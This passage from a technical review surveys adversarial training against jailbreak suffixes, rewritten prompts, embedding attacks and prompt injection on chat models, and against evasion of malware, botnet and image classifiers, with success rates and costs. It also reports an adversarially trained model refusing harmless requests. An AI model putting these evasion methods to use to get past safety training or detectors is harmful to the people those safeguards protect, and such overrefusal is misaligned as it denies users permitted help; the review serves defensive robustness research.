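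Doubling the training length from 10 to 20 multiplies *M*_train⁴ by 16. The bound then stays the same if *M*_test² grows 16-fold, so the test suffix can be four times as long, for example 400 instead of 100. If the test length doesn't change, doubling the training length divides the last term by 16.

However, because of the factor *N*², the last term is small only if *M*_train is at least about √(*N* × *M*_test). The proof assumes that suffixes are not much longer than the prompt, so this minimum is at least roughly *M*_test. If *N* and *M*_test are both 100, the last term is 10,000 for a training length of 10 and 1 for a training length of 100, ignoring constants. The square root therefore describes how the bound changes with length, but it doesn't show that training on 10-token suffixes is enough to resist 100-token ones.

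An upper bound can be far above the actual error, so a high bound doesn't prove that training on short suffixes fails. The attacker in the toy model only wants a wrong number, while a jailbreaker wants a particular answer from a model with many nonlinear layers. The proof is a reason to try training on short suffixes, but experiments are needed to show whether it works on real models.

### Short suffixes on real models

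Fu and colleagues tested five chat models: Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. Each has seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. They trained versions of each model on suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Each training run used about 1,000 adversarial examples, mixed with seven times as many ordinary requests. Generating each example took 150 steps of GCG with 64 candidates per step, or 9,600 runs of the model. The GCG attacks in the test ran for 500 steps. An attack counted as successful if a judge model found any of ten responses harmful.

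Training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30% in every setting, including against 120-token suffixes. After this training, GCG's success rate on Mistral was between 6% and 11% at every test length. On Llama-3, it was between 1% and 8%, and was lowest for the longer suffixes. For these two models, training on short suffixes worked better than expected from the formula, because longer attacks had no clear advantage.

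For each model, Fu and colleagues also calculated the correlation between attack success and √*M*_test/*M*_train over all 48 combinations of lengths. For GCG, it was above 0.7 on all five models. This supports the claim only weakly, because the training length varied tenfold and we would expect a high correlation if training on longer attacks simply helps. The correlation also doesn't show that the square root describes the effect of test length better than another function would.

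The correlation was less consistent for suffix attacks not used in training. For the GCQ attack, it was about 0.7 on Mistral, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 but zero on Llama-3. For BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time, it was 0.58 on Qwen2.5 and 0.26 on Llama-3, where it was not statistically significant. Two other attacks showed little correlation on most models because they almost never succeeded after training. When Fu and colleagues trained Vicuna and Qwen2.5 on BEAST suffixes instead, the correlation was significant for both BEAST and GCG.

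The table shows Vicuna's training time and its resistance to two attacks that don't append a suffix. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request. DeepInception uses a role-play scenario written by people.

| Suffix length in training | Training time | PAIR succeeds | DeepInception succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 84% | 76% |
| 5 tokens | 10.2 hours | 53% | 39% |
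| 10 tokens | 11.3 hours | 48% | 15% |
| 20 tokens | 13.8 hours | 42% | 0% |
| 30 tokens | 16.0 hours | 50% | 0% |
| 40 tokens | 18.2 hours | 44% | 0% |
| 50 tokens | 20.4 hours | 55% | 0% |

Training on suffixes of any length helped against PAIR, but longer suffixes helped no more than short ones. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5, where PAIR's success rate fell from 71% to between 17% and 26%. Training a model to resist gibberish suffixes apparently protects it only partly against fluently rewritten prompts.

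Shortening the suffixes saves less time than the square root might suggest, because every search step has to run the whole model regardless of suffix length. Training on 20 tokens takes about a third less time than training on 50, and training on 5 still takes half as long as training on 50. At the rate in the table, training Vicuna on 120 tokens would take about 36 hours.

### Training compute against attack compute

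Defenders can also save computation by stopping the search early. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how much protection a given amount of training provides. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers by replacing the last layer. The six classification tasks included detecting spam and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. GCG searched for a separate ten-token suffix for each text, and succeeded if the suffix made the model mislabel a text it had classified correctly.

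Larger models were not always harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack almost always succeeded against the smallest model but succeeded less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about a fiftieth its size. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures the computation needed to jailbreak chat models, similarly found that larger models took more computation to attack but were not reliably more robust.

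Adversarial training was more dependable. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model on 200 texts, added the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from unaltered data. Each attack ran for about 8 steps in the early rounds and 64 by the end, because short attacks stopped working as the model improved. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most of the image and malware studies. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to become equally robust, but more total computation.

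The attacker could still succeed more often by searching for longer. Howe and colleagues fitted the success rate ρ with

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=C\,\kappa^{a}$$

where κ is the computation spent on the attack, and *C* and *a* are constants for each model and task. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and the attack succeeds 2% of the time. Quadrupling the computation doubles the odds, so the success rate rises to about 4%. Under this formula, attack success has no ceiling below 100%, and hardening only makes each level of success more expensive.

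Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. For every model size, the computation the attacker needed grew more slowly than the computation the defender used for training, so the attacker gains when both sides double their computation. If the attacker's computation grew with the square root of the defender's, for example, a defender who used four times as much would only double the amount the attacker needs.

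The larger the model, the more computation an attack required for a given amount of computation used on defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking could eventually take more computation than defending if this trend continues, but this extrapolates beyond the models they tested.

Comparing the computation used for the whole training run with that used to attack one message makes the defender's position look worse than it is, because one training run protects against every later message. In one test on spam, the defender used 0.001% of the computation used for pretraining, the model's initial training on large amounts of text. An attack that used a tenth of the defender's computation on each message then succeeded less than 10% of the time, down from 50%. An attacker who sends more than ten such messages uses more computation than the defender did, unless the same suffix works on many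 messages.

### Stronger attacks and different positions

As in the malware study, training on short attacks protected against longer ones. Howe and colleagues trained models on attacks of up to 64 steps, and models of all sizes also resisted attacks of 128 steps. Training on GCG attacks also protected against BEAST, a weaker attack.

Training on random strings was a poor substitute for training on the results of a guided search. The random attack tried up to about 2,000 suffixes per text, while the longest GCG searches tried about 8,000 candidates. Small models benefited somewhat, as GCG's success rate against them fell from above 95% to below 75%, but larger models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that a small model learns a simple rule for ignoring unexpected endings, which helps a model that almost always fails but adds little to a better one.

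Training on adversarial suffixes could fail to protect a model when the attacker put the string elsewhere in the text. Larger models trained on suffixes were almost as robust when the string came 90% of the way through the text as when it came at the end, but on spam, small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the start, the training did not reliably protect any model. This result comes from a single run for each model, because attacks at the start of a text take much more computation. A defender who trains only on suffixes may remain vulnerable to an equally simple attack, and could probably prevent this by varying the string's position during training.

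### Perturbing embeddings instead of tokens

A language model's first layer converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change gradually. Xhonneux and colleagues use PGD to shift the embeddings of a harmful request, which avoids the token search. Kireev and colleagues similarly allowed mixed categories when training fraud detectors.

However, their simulated attack covered every change a real fraudster could afford, whereas the embedding attack does not include the real text attacks, so any protection against those has to transfer from training on the embedding attack. On the seven-billion-parameter models, the attack could move each embedding by only 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding's length, which is probably too little to turn one token into another, and it adds no suffix.

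Xhonneux and colleagues developed two versions. CAT trains the model to refuse the shifted requests and to make the harmful answer less likely. It also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. CAPO doesn't need ordinary conversations because its loss discourages the model from moving far from its original behavior. CAPO's full training run took 299 times fewer passes than R2D2's, and CAT's took about 700 times fewer. Part of this reduction comes from training on fewer examples, but the number of passes per adversarial example also fell by a factor of about 128.

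The next table shows attack success rates before and after training. Each test used 40 harmful requests, so one request changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

| Model and training | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 40% → 0% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 27.5% → 12.5% |
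| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% |

Protection transferred well to GCG on every model, even though training included no real suffixes. It transferred much less consistently to PAIR, and Mistral-7B still answered most of PAIR's rewritten requests. Training with the CAPO loss but no embedding attack had almost no effect on GCG, so the improvement came from the perturbations.

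Training with one attack step worked about as well as training with ten. On Gemma-2B, one-step CAPO lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version, but it also reduced scores on knowledge and reasoning tests slightly more. Xhonneux and colleagues tested the one-step model only against GCG, so it is unclear whether it has weaknesses like those of image classifiers after catastrophic overfitting.

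A model can also appear robust by refusing too much. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as the harmful ones in the training data. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them, and Phi-3-mini with CAT answered 65%. The other embedding-trained models answered at least 90%. The R2D2 model refused a command to tell a story but agreed when asked politely, which suggests it had partly learned to recognize the grammar of the training requests rather than their content.

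### Why embedding training transfers, and what it costs

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, extended the toy model to explain why this transfer occurs. They added an embedding matrix, trained the model on shifted embeddings, and proved a bound on the error when an attacker shifts the original inputs:

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

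Here ε is the size of the embedding shifts in training, ρ is the size of the attacker's shifts, and *M* is the number of examples the attacker shifts. The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε lowers the bound, so training on shifted embeddings protects against attacks on the inputs.

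But in this toy model, a very large ε makes the prediction close to zero for every prompt. Attackers can't exploit the model because the examples barely affect its prediction. A chat model that refused every request would be robust in the same way. The theory therefore explains why larger perturbations make a model harder to attack, but it doesn't show whether the model stays useful.

Fu and Wang trained six models with CAT and tested them against six text attacks. To measure usefulness, they gave each model ordinary requests and had a judge model compare its answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

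| Model | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | Wins against Davinci003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 85% → 13% | 64% → 8% | 77% → 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% → 7% | 56% → 12% | 91% → 16% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41% → 24% | 24% → 13% | 87% → 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% → 3% | 42% → 5% | 86% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% → 21% | 46% → 15% | 91% → 77% |
| Gemma-2B | 42% → 18% | 21% → 4% | 64% → 42% |

PAIR's success rate fell much further on Mistral-7B than in the tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, who used an earlier version of the model. But the retrained Mistral also lost most of its comparisons on ordinary requests. A model this damaged would probably give worse answers to harmful requests too, so some of the apparent robustness may come from lost ability. The Qwen2.5 results are better evidence for the method, because that model became much more robust and remained fairly useful.

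Training took 6 to 17 minutes, compared with 9 to 20 hours for the suffix training by Fu and colleagues. After suffix training, models won close to half or more of their comparisons with Davinci003, so the faster method may be more damaging on some models. The attack success rates in the two papers cannot be compared directly, because Fu and Wang averaged over five responses instead of counting an attack as successful if any of ten was harmful.

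Fu and Wang also added a penalty that makes the singular values more equal, as their bound suggests. The penalty raised Vicuna's win rate from 37% to 65% and slightly weakened its protection, but it lowered Llama-3.1's win rate from 46% to 30%. *MixAT* (2025) instead adds some real text attacks to the embedding perturbations. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as an improvement that takes about as long as CAT or CAPO.

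### Where transfer to real text fails

Training on embedding attacks worked no better than training on fixed text in a test on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. *SecPO* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on text attacks written in advance and, separately, on six kinds of embedding attack. The fixed text reduced attack success to 1.8%, while the embedding attacks left it between 2.2% and 7.0%. The differences are small and come from one model, but fixed text requires no search during training, so using embeddings would save the defender no compute in this case.

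Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models still fail when someone puts a harmful request in the past tense or translates it into another language. Neither attack requires gradients or a long search. The paper attributes these failures to training data that covers too few of the ways people can phrase a request. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that methods that perturb a model's deeper layers train on too narrow a range of harmful responses.

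If this diagnosis is right, searching harder for attacks around the same requests won't help much. Hu and colleagues use a second language model to generate more varied requests and responses, and apply embedding attacks to them. They report much higher robustness than earlier methods achieved.

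## Cheap examples of a different kind from the attack

A five-step search for a jailbreak suffix makes the same kind of change as a 500-step search, so training on its results prepares a model for a weaker form of the real attack. Shifted embeddings are a different kind of change, because nobody can type them. Many of the other training examples that take the least compute to make also contain changes that an attacker couldn't make or would have no reason to make. Training on such examples helps only if they reveal weaknesses that the real attack also uses.

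### Changing the numbers or changing the object

Many classifiers take only a feature vector as input, not the object itself. Altering the vector takes only arithmetic, but often no real object could match the new numbers. Dyrmishi and colleagues give an example from the detection of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The features include the number of bytes sent, the number of connections and the bytes per connection. If a computer sends 6,000 bytes over three connections, the third feature is 2,000. PGD might lower that feature to 1,500 and leave the other two unchanged, but no real traffic could have those three values.

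Consistent numbers are still not enough, because one edit to a program usually changes many features, and there is no general way to work backwards from features to the edits that would produce them. AIMED, the realistic malware attack mentioned at the start of the report, therefore edits the program file, runs it on an isolated computer to check that it still works, computes its features and queries the detector. It then repeats this with variations on the most promising versions.

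Some attacks change feature vectors only in ways that known rules allow. FENCE, which targets botnet detectors, groups related features and recalculates the whole group when it changes one of them. MoEvA2 applies similar rules for Windows programs, but the vectors it produces may still not correspond to any program. Dyrmishi and colleagues classify FENCE's examples as realistic and MoEvA2's as unrealistic.

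For text, their cheap attack is DeepWordBug, which alters characters, for example changing "poorly executed comedy" to "pKorly executed comedy". Their realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms, as in "faintly executed comedy". A proofreading tool filtered out 87% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and 7% of TextFooler's. Whether a misspelling is unrealistic depends on the threat model, though. Spammers have long misspelled words on purpose, and a filter with no spelling checker has to classify their messages with the misspellings intact.

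| Task | Cheap attack, time per example | Realistic attack, time per example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug, 0.15 s | PWWS, 0.57 s | 3.8 |
| Text | DeepWordBug, 0.15 s | TextFooler, 0.7 s | 4.7 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD, 0.12 s | FENCE, 0.95 s | 7.9 |
| Windows malware | PGD, 0.002 s | AIMED, 45.3 s | 22,650 |

MoEvA2 takes 36 seconds per example, so unrealistic attacks aren't always fast. Slow attacks also burden attackers much less than they burden defenders. Dyrmishi and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs up to four attempts on average to succeed once, which would take about three minutes with AIMED.

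### Complete, partial and almost no protection

For each task, Dyrmishi and colleagues hardened one model on cheap examples and another on the same number of realistic ones, then tested both with a realistic attack. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Data | Attack in the test | No hardening | Cheap examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
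| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

On text, training on misspellings gave 12% to 31% of the improvement that training on TextFooler gave. Against PWWS, an attack neither model had trained on, it gave 36% to 56%. Dyrmishi and colleagues then trained on misspellings for 20 passes through the data instead of five, which meant four times as many examples, but the models never matched those trained on TextFooler. Generating four misspelled examples takes 0.6 seconds and generating one TextFooler example takes 0.7, so the more realistic TextFooler examples were the better choice even for about the same generation time.

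On malware, the gain from PGD examples was about six programs out of more than a thousand. Using 6,000 quickly generated examples instead of 1,500 made no difference, and neither did switching to MoEvA2. Training on 1,500 AIMED examples worked well, and generating them one at a time would take about 19 hours. A defender who retrains a detector once may therefore have time to generate realistic examples, but continuous adversarial training would take far longer.

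The perfect scores on botnet traffic cover only malicious traffic, so a detector that flagged everything would also score 100%. To check performance on unaltered traffic, Dyrmishi and colleagues used ROC AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random malicious example a higher score than a random harmless one. For Neris, it fell only from 97.5% to 97.3% after PGD training. For Rbot, it was 63.5% even before hardening, when guessing would give 50%. ROC AUC doesn't take the detector's threshold into account, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the detector would raise.

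Training on PGD examples also hurt ordinary detection less than training on realistic examples did. On Virut, ROC AUC fell from 80.0% to 78.8% with PGD examples and to 71.9% with FENCE examples.

### Direction, size and features

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain these results by how closely the cheap changes resemble the realistic ones. They measure direction by the cosine of the angle between the two changes to the same input, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They measure size by "aggressiveness":

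$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{D(x,\hat x)}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

Here *D* is distance, *x* is the original input and *x̂* is the altered one. *x*ⁿⁿ is the nearest real example of the attacker's target class that the model classifies correctly. If the nearest such harmless program is 10 units away and the attack moves the malware by 2 units, its aggressiveness is 0.2.

| Data | Cosine | Aggressiveness, cheap attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack | Protection from cheap training |
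|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Complete |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Complete |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Complete |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | Almost none |

The malware result fits this explanation, since PGD hardly moved the inputs and moved them in a different direction from AIMED. The difference between the text and botnet results doesn't fit. On film reviews, the cheap and realistic attacks moved inputs in about the same direction and nearly as far, yet the protection was partial. Protection was complete on Neris, even though the realistic attack moved inputs four times as far as the cheap one.

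Dyrmishi and colleagues explain this by other properties. TextFooler's examples were more spread out than DeepWordBug's, by 72% for positive film reviews, so training on DeepWordBug's misspellings left some regions uncovered. In the botnet data, both attacks changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443. Both explanations are plausible, but there are only three tasks and each is explained by a different property, so it would be hard to find a result that contradicted the account.

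The measurements also differ between tasks, comparing feature vectors for botnets and malware but signals in the model's last hidden layer for text. A two-class model separates its classes along a single direction in that layer, so any two successful attacks would probably look similar there. Two of the malware figures are probably swapped. The standard deviation of aggressiveness is given as 0 for AIMED and 629 for MoEvA2, but MoEvA2's mean is only 0.02, and a quantity that can't be negative couldn't vary that much around such a small mean in a sample of this size. If so, a few extreme files account for much of AIMED's average of 42.

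Differences other than direction and size could explain the results on their own. The text model was a language model fine-tuned on adversarial examples after one ordinary training pass. The botnet detector was a neural network that trained on new examples continuously. The malware detector was a random forest, a type of tree ensemble, and Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained it only once. Since PGD doesn't work on trees, they made the PGD examples on a separate neural network. Many of those examples may not have fooled the forest, in which case it would have had little to learn from them. The raw-byte detector that Lucas and colleagues trained on non-working files did gain some protection, which is another reason not to conclude that unrealistic examples are useless for training malware detectors.

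### Android malware: when realistic examples fail

A better test keeps the model and training method the same and changes only the examples. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) did this for Android apps in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, training more than 1,000 detectors. They used two sets of yes-or-no features, DREBIN and RAMDA. DREBIN has very many features, few of which apply to any one app. RAMDA has far fewer, and more of them apply to each app. Each attack's budget was the number of features it could change.

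The two attacks that take little compute were PGD and JSMA, which changes the most influential features and usually fools the model by only a small margin. The two realistic attacks were PK-Greedy, which uses full knowledge of the detector, and EvadeDroid, which works without knowledge of its internals. The table shows the gain in a neural network's robust accuracy, in percentage points, from training on different examples.

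| Features and budget | Training examples | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, 50 changes | JSMA (cheap) | 59.3 | 48.4 |
| DREBIN, 50 changes | PK-Greedy | 63.6 | 0.3 |
| DREBIN, 80 changes | JSMA (cheap) | 36.3 | 50.9 |
| DREBIN, 80 changes | EvadeDroid | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| RAMDA, 90 changes | JSMA (cheap) | 47.8 | 61.0 |
| RAMDA, 90 changes | PK-Greedy | 63.2 | 31.0 |
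| RAMDA, 50 changes | JSMA (cheap) | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| RAMDA, 50 changes | EvadeDroid | 86.0 | 84.8 |

With DREBIN features, training on PK-Greedy examples protected the network against PK-Greedy and almost nothing else. Training on JSMA examples worked nearly as well against PK-Greedy and far better against EvadeDroid, where it even beat training on EvadeDroid examples. With RAMDA features, training on EvadeDroid examples worked best against both attacks. Realistic examples can therefore be too narrow, especially when there are so many features that one attack reaches only a few of the network's weak points.

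Whether training on JSMA or PGD worked better depended on the model. On the neural network, JSMA training beat PGD training in all eight comparisons. On a linear detector with DREBIN features, PGD training gained 46 points against PK-Greedy and JSMA training gained 0.4. But PGD training lowered the linear detector's F1 score from 86.1% to 72.6%, while training on PK-Greedy lowered it only to 85.1%. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The neural network's F1 score hardly changed with any kind of training.

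Bostani and colleagues also disagree with Dyrmishi and colleagues about whether more examples help. When they raised the share of malware altered in training from 10% to 100%, the neural networks often became more robust. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because the cheap examples for Windows malware did not help in the first place. The text results are harder to reconcile with the Android ones, since misspellings helped at first but adding more brought no further improvement. However, the extra examples in that experiment came from the same sentences.

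Some of the figures are probably noisy. One decision tree had a robust accuracy of 58% after training with a budget of 50 changes, 19% with 55 and 49% with 60. Bostani and colleagues considered it impractical to repeat every experiment, and individual figures could be far off. The finding that PK-Greedy training doesn't transfer is more convincing, because it also appeared in the linear model and the decision tree.

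Bostani and colleagues favor feature overlap as the explanation. With RAMDA features, EvadeDroid training and JSMA training often changed the same features that both realistic attacks later changed. This supports part of Dyrmishi and colleagues' account, although the plots cover only a few combinations that had already given interesting results.

### Imitating real changes at low cost

A defender can train on the feature vector that a working program would have, without building the program. Bostani and colleagues used this to speed up the realistic attacks, which normally take more than 200 seconds per example. They worked out in advance how each possible edit to an app changes its features, then applied those changes directly to the vectors. This reduced the time to about one second per example, though training a neural network on PK-Greedy could still take 15 hours per pass through the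 data.

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, applied the same principle to a classifier in a commercial antivirus product. The classifier reads a report of what a program did during 150 seconds in an isolated computer, including the files it opened, the commands it ran and the system functions it looked up. Editing the reports directly took 45 hours, while running every altered program to get a new report would have taken about seven years.

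The attack could only make edits that a real program could cause. It could add or replace entries in any part of the report, but it couldn't replace system functions, because this might break the program. It couldn't delete entries. If it renamed a file, it had to use the new name everywhere.

A reinforcement learning agent learned to choose what to edit, where, and what to put there, earning a reward of 1 when a malicious report got past the classifier and 0 when it didn't. In each of 15 rounds, the agent attacked the latest version of the classifier, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues then trained the classifier on the altered reports and the originals. For the final test, they trained a new agent against the finished classifier, because the old agent's examples would have resembled the training data.

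Before hardening, the agent succeeded 73.8% of the time with up to 1,000 edits and 80.2% with up to 2,000. An average report has about 1,000 entries, so both limits are generous. Training with gradient-based changes left the success rates at 72.2% and 71.8%. Training with feasible edits lowered them to 0% and 1.6%, and accuracy on unaltered reports rose from 99.0% to 99.1%.

This is strong evidence that attacks on feature vectors can work as training examples if they follow the effects of real changes. It is weaker evidence that the classifier is secure, because the test used the same set of edits and the same kind of agent as the training. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues prove that an attacker's best possible success rate measures robustness to a given set of edits. But a trained agent may do worse than the best possible attacker, as the weaker search did in the Android study by McFadden and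 colleagues.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also exclude deletions from their set of edits because deletions would require rewriting the source code, but attackers who write their own malware have that code. The malware came from just three families, chosen because they misbehave even without an internet connection, and the team checked the edits on only a handful of running programs.

### When one kind of change makes another easier

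Image classifiers don't have the problem of impossible feature vectors, but they can still lose protection when the attacker switches to a different kind of change.

In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016), Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph hardened a tree ensemble that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s. Their fast attack could change up to 28 of an image's 784 pixels by any amount. They added one tree at a time, and before each new tree they attacked all 11,876 training images, producing more than 11 million adversarial examples over 1,000 rounds. The error rate on unaltered digits fell from 0.25% to 0.20%.

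Kantchelian and colleagues then looked for the smallest change that would fool each model on 100 images. The hardened ensemble was the hardest of the eight models to fool by the number of pixels changed, but it was easier to fool than the original ensemble by the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. The exact solver hadn't finished after a day on the hardened model, so they used the smallest change found within an hour. A longer search could only make that model look weaker, so its loss on the three norms is more certain than its gain on pixels changed.

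Tramèr and Boneh proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that a conflict of this kind is sometimes unavoidable. In their example, an input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and usually matches the correct class. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.02 in the direction of the correct class and random noise of standard deviation 1, their sum averages 200 in that direction with a standard deviation of 100. The sum therefore gives the correct class about 98% of the time.

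An attacker who can change every feature by 0.04 shifts the sum of the weak features by 400. Its average becomes −200, and a classifier that relies on those features is wrong about 98% of the time. The same attack only moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.96. An attacker who can instead make changes that add up to 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but changes of that total size barely affect the sum of the weak features. A classifier can therefore resist the first attack by using the strong feature, or the second by using the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can average better than 50% accuracy across both attacks, which is the accuracy of always giving the same answer.

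Results on real images are less extreme. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained one network against changes of up to 4/255 to every pixel (L∞) and another against changes with a limited total across all pixels (L1). The L∞ network classified 71% of images correctly under the L∞ attack but only about 19% under the L1 attack. The L1 network classified 66% correctly under the L1 attack and 53% under the L∞ attack. Robustness therefore transferred much better from L1 to L∞ than from L∞ to L1.

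In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found a similar imbalance on larger photographs. They tested five kinds of change: changes limited by each of the three norms, changes to the numbers JPEG compression uses to represent a picture, and elastic deformations, which shift pixels as if the picture were printed on rubber. Training on L2 changes protected slightly less against L∞ attacks than L∞ training did, but more against all the others. Training on large elastic deformations made networks more robust to those deformations but less robust to every other attack.

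Kang and colleagues tested each kind of change at six or seven sizes because results from a single size can mislead. If the L1 budget is large and the L∞ budget is small, L1 attacks look harder to resist than they are. In each attack, they tried to produce one randomly chosen wrong answer. This is harder than producing just any wrong answer, so their accuracy figures are probably higher than they would be otherwise.

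### Training on several kinds of change

One response is to train on several kinds of example at once. Tramèr and Boneh tried training on all the examples for each image, and on only the one with the highest loss. The second method worked slightly better on CIFAR-10 with L∞ and L1 attacks. It produced a network that correctly classified 61.1% of images whichever of the two attacks was used, compared with 16.4% for L∞ training alone and 53.1% for L1 training alone. If defending against one attack didn't conflict with defending against the other, a single network could have reached 66.2%. The computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks, which offsets some of the savings from using attacks that need little computation.

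Resisting each kind of change separately may not be enough if the attacker can mix them. Another of their networks was 65.7% accurate when the attacker could use either L∞ changes or a small rotation and shift of the picture. Its accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of the two.

Later methods have not removed the conflict. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) covers 21 attacks. One of its experiments briefly trained a network on one kind of attack at a time and tested it against all the others before and after. Training on natural-looking changes often reduced robustness to changes limited by a norm. The short training may explain some of this reduction, because training on pixel attacks reduced robustness even to pixel attacks. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes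 the gains from all the main approaches as limited, and larger models and combinations of several models as too computationally demanding for practical use.

Papers combine results across attacks in different ways, so readers have to check which method a paper uses. Tramèr and Boneh count an image as correct only if it survives every kind of attack. *Generalist++* (2025) reports "union robustness", but defines it as the average of the accuracies under L∞ and L2 attacks. The two measures can give very different scores. The L∞-trained network above averages 44.9% over the two attacks but gets only 16.4% of images right if the attacker can choose between them.

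### When a cheap substitute is likely to work

Cheap examples are most likely to help when they change the same features as the real attack, in the same direction and at least as far. The botnet results suggest that smaller changes can work if one feature dominates the attack, but relying on this would be risky. The examples should also fool the model being hardened, and keep fooling it as training continues. The model has to be flexible enough to learn from them without losing much accuracy, which favors neural networks over linear models. If the attacker has several ways to evade the classifier, the examples need to cover them all.

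A defender can check much of this before a full training run. A few hundred realistic examples are enough to see which features the real attack changes and by how much. Generating 400 with AIMED would take about five hours. If the attack used to make the training examples doesn't change those features, or changes them in the wrong direction, the defender can adjust that attack's limits or add rules that imitate real edits.

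Next, the defender runs a small training experiment with three copies of the model. One trains on cheap examples, one on the same number of realistic examples, and one on ordinary data for the same length of time, in case extra training alone makes a difference. The defender then runs the realistic attack from scratch against each copy, using objects that were not in the training data.

Detecting a smaller gain takes more test objects. An improvement from 76% to 95%, as in the malware study, is about four times its standard error with 100 programs per model. An improvement from 5.5% to 9.3%, as on film reviews, needs nearly 400 reviews per model to reach twice its standard error. The test should also include a second realistic attack, since a detector trained on PK-Greedy looked well protected until it was tested against EvadeDroid. False alarms should be counted at the threshold the defender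 will use.

If the copy trained on cheap examples is no more robust than the one trained on ordinary data, Dyrmishi and colleagues advise against generating more of the same. The defender then has to generate examples with a different attack or use realistic ones. If the copy trained on cheap examples is somewhat more robust, Bostani and colleagues recommend raising the share of adversarial examples gradually as long as robustness keeps improving and accuracy on unaltered inputs stays acceptable.

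## Raising the human effort an attack takes

Many attacks on language models come from people who reword a request until the model answers it. Finding such an attack takes mostly working time, so researchers test whether hardening a classifier has helped by having people attack it and measuring how many minutes or hours they need.

### A filter for injuries in stories

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports an early measurement of this kind, made at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. A language model continued short stories by a sentence, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. The classifier was first trained on about 166,000 excerpts that contractors had labeled.

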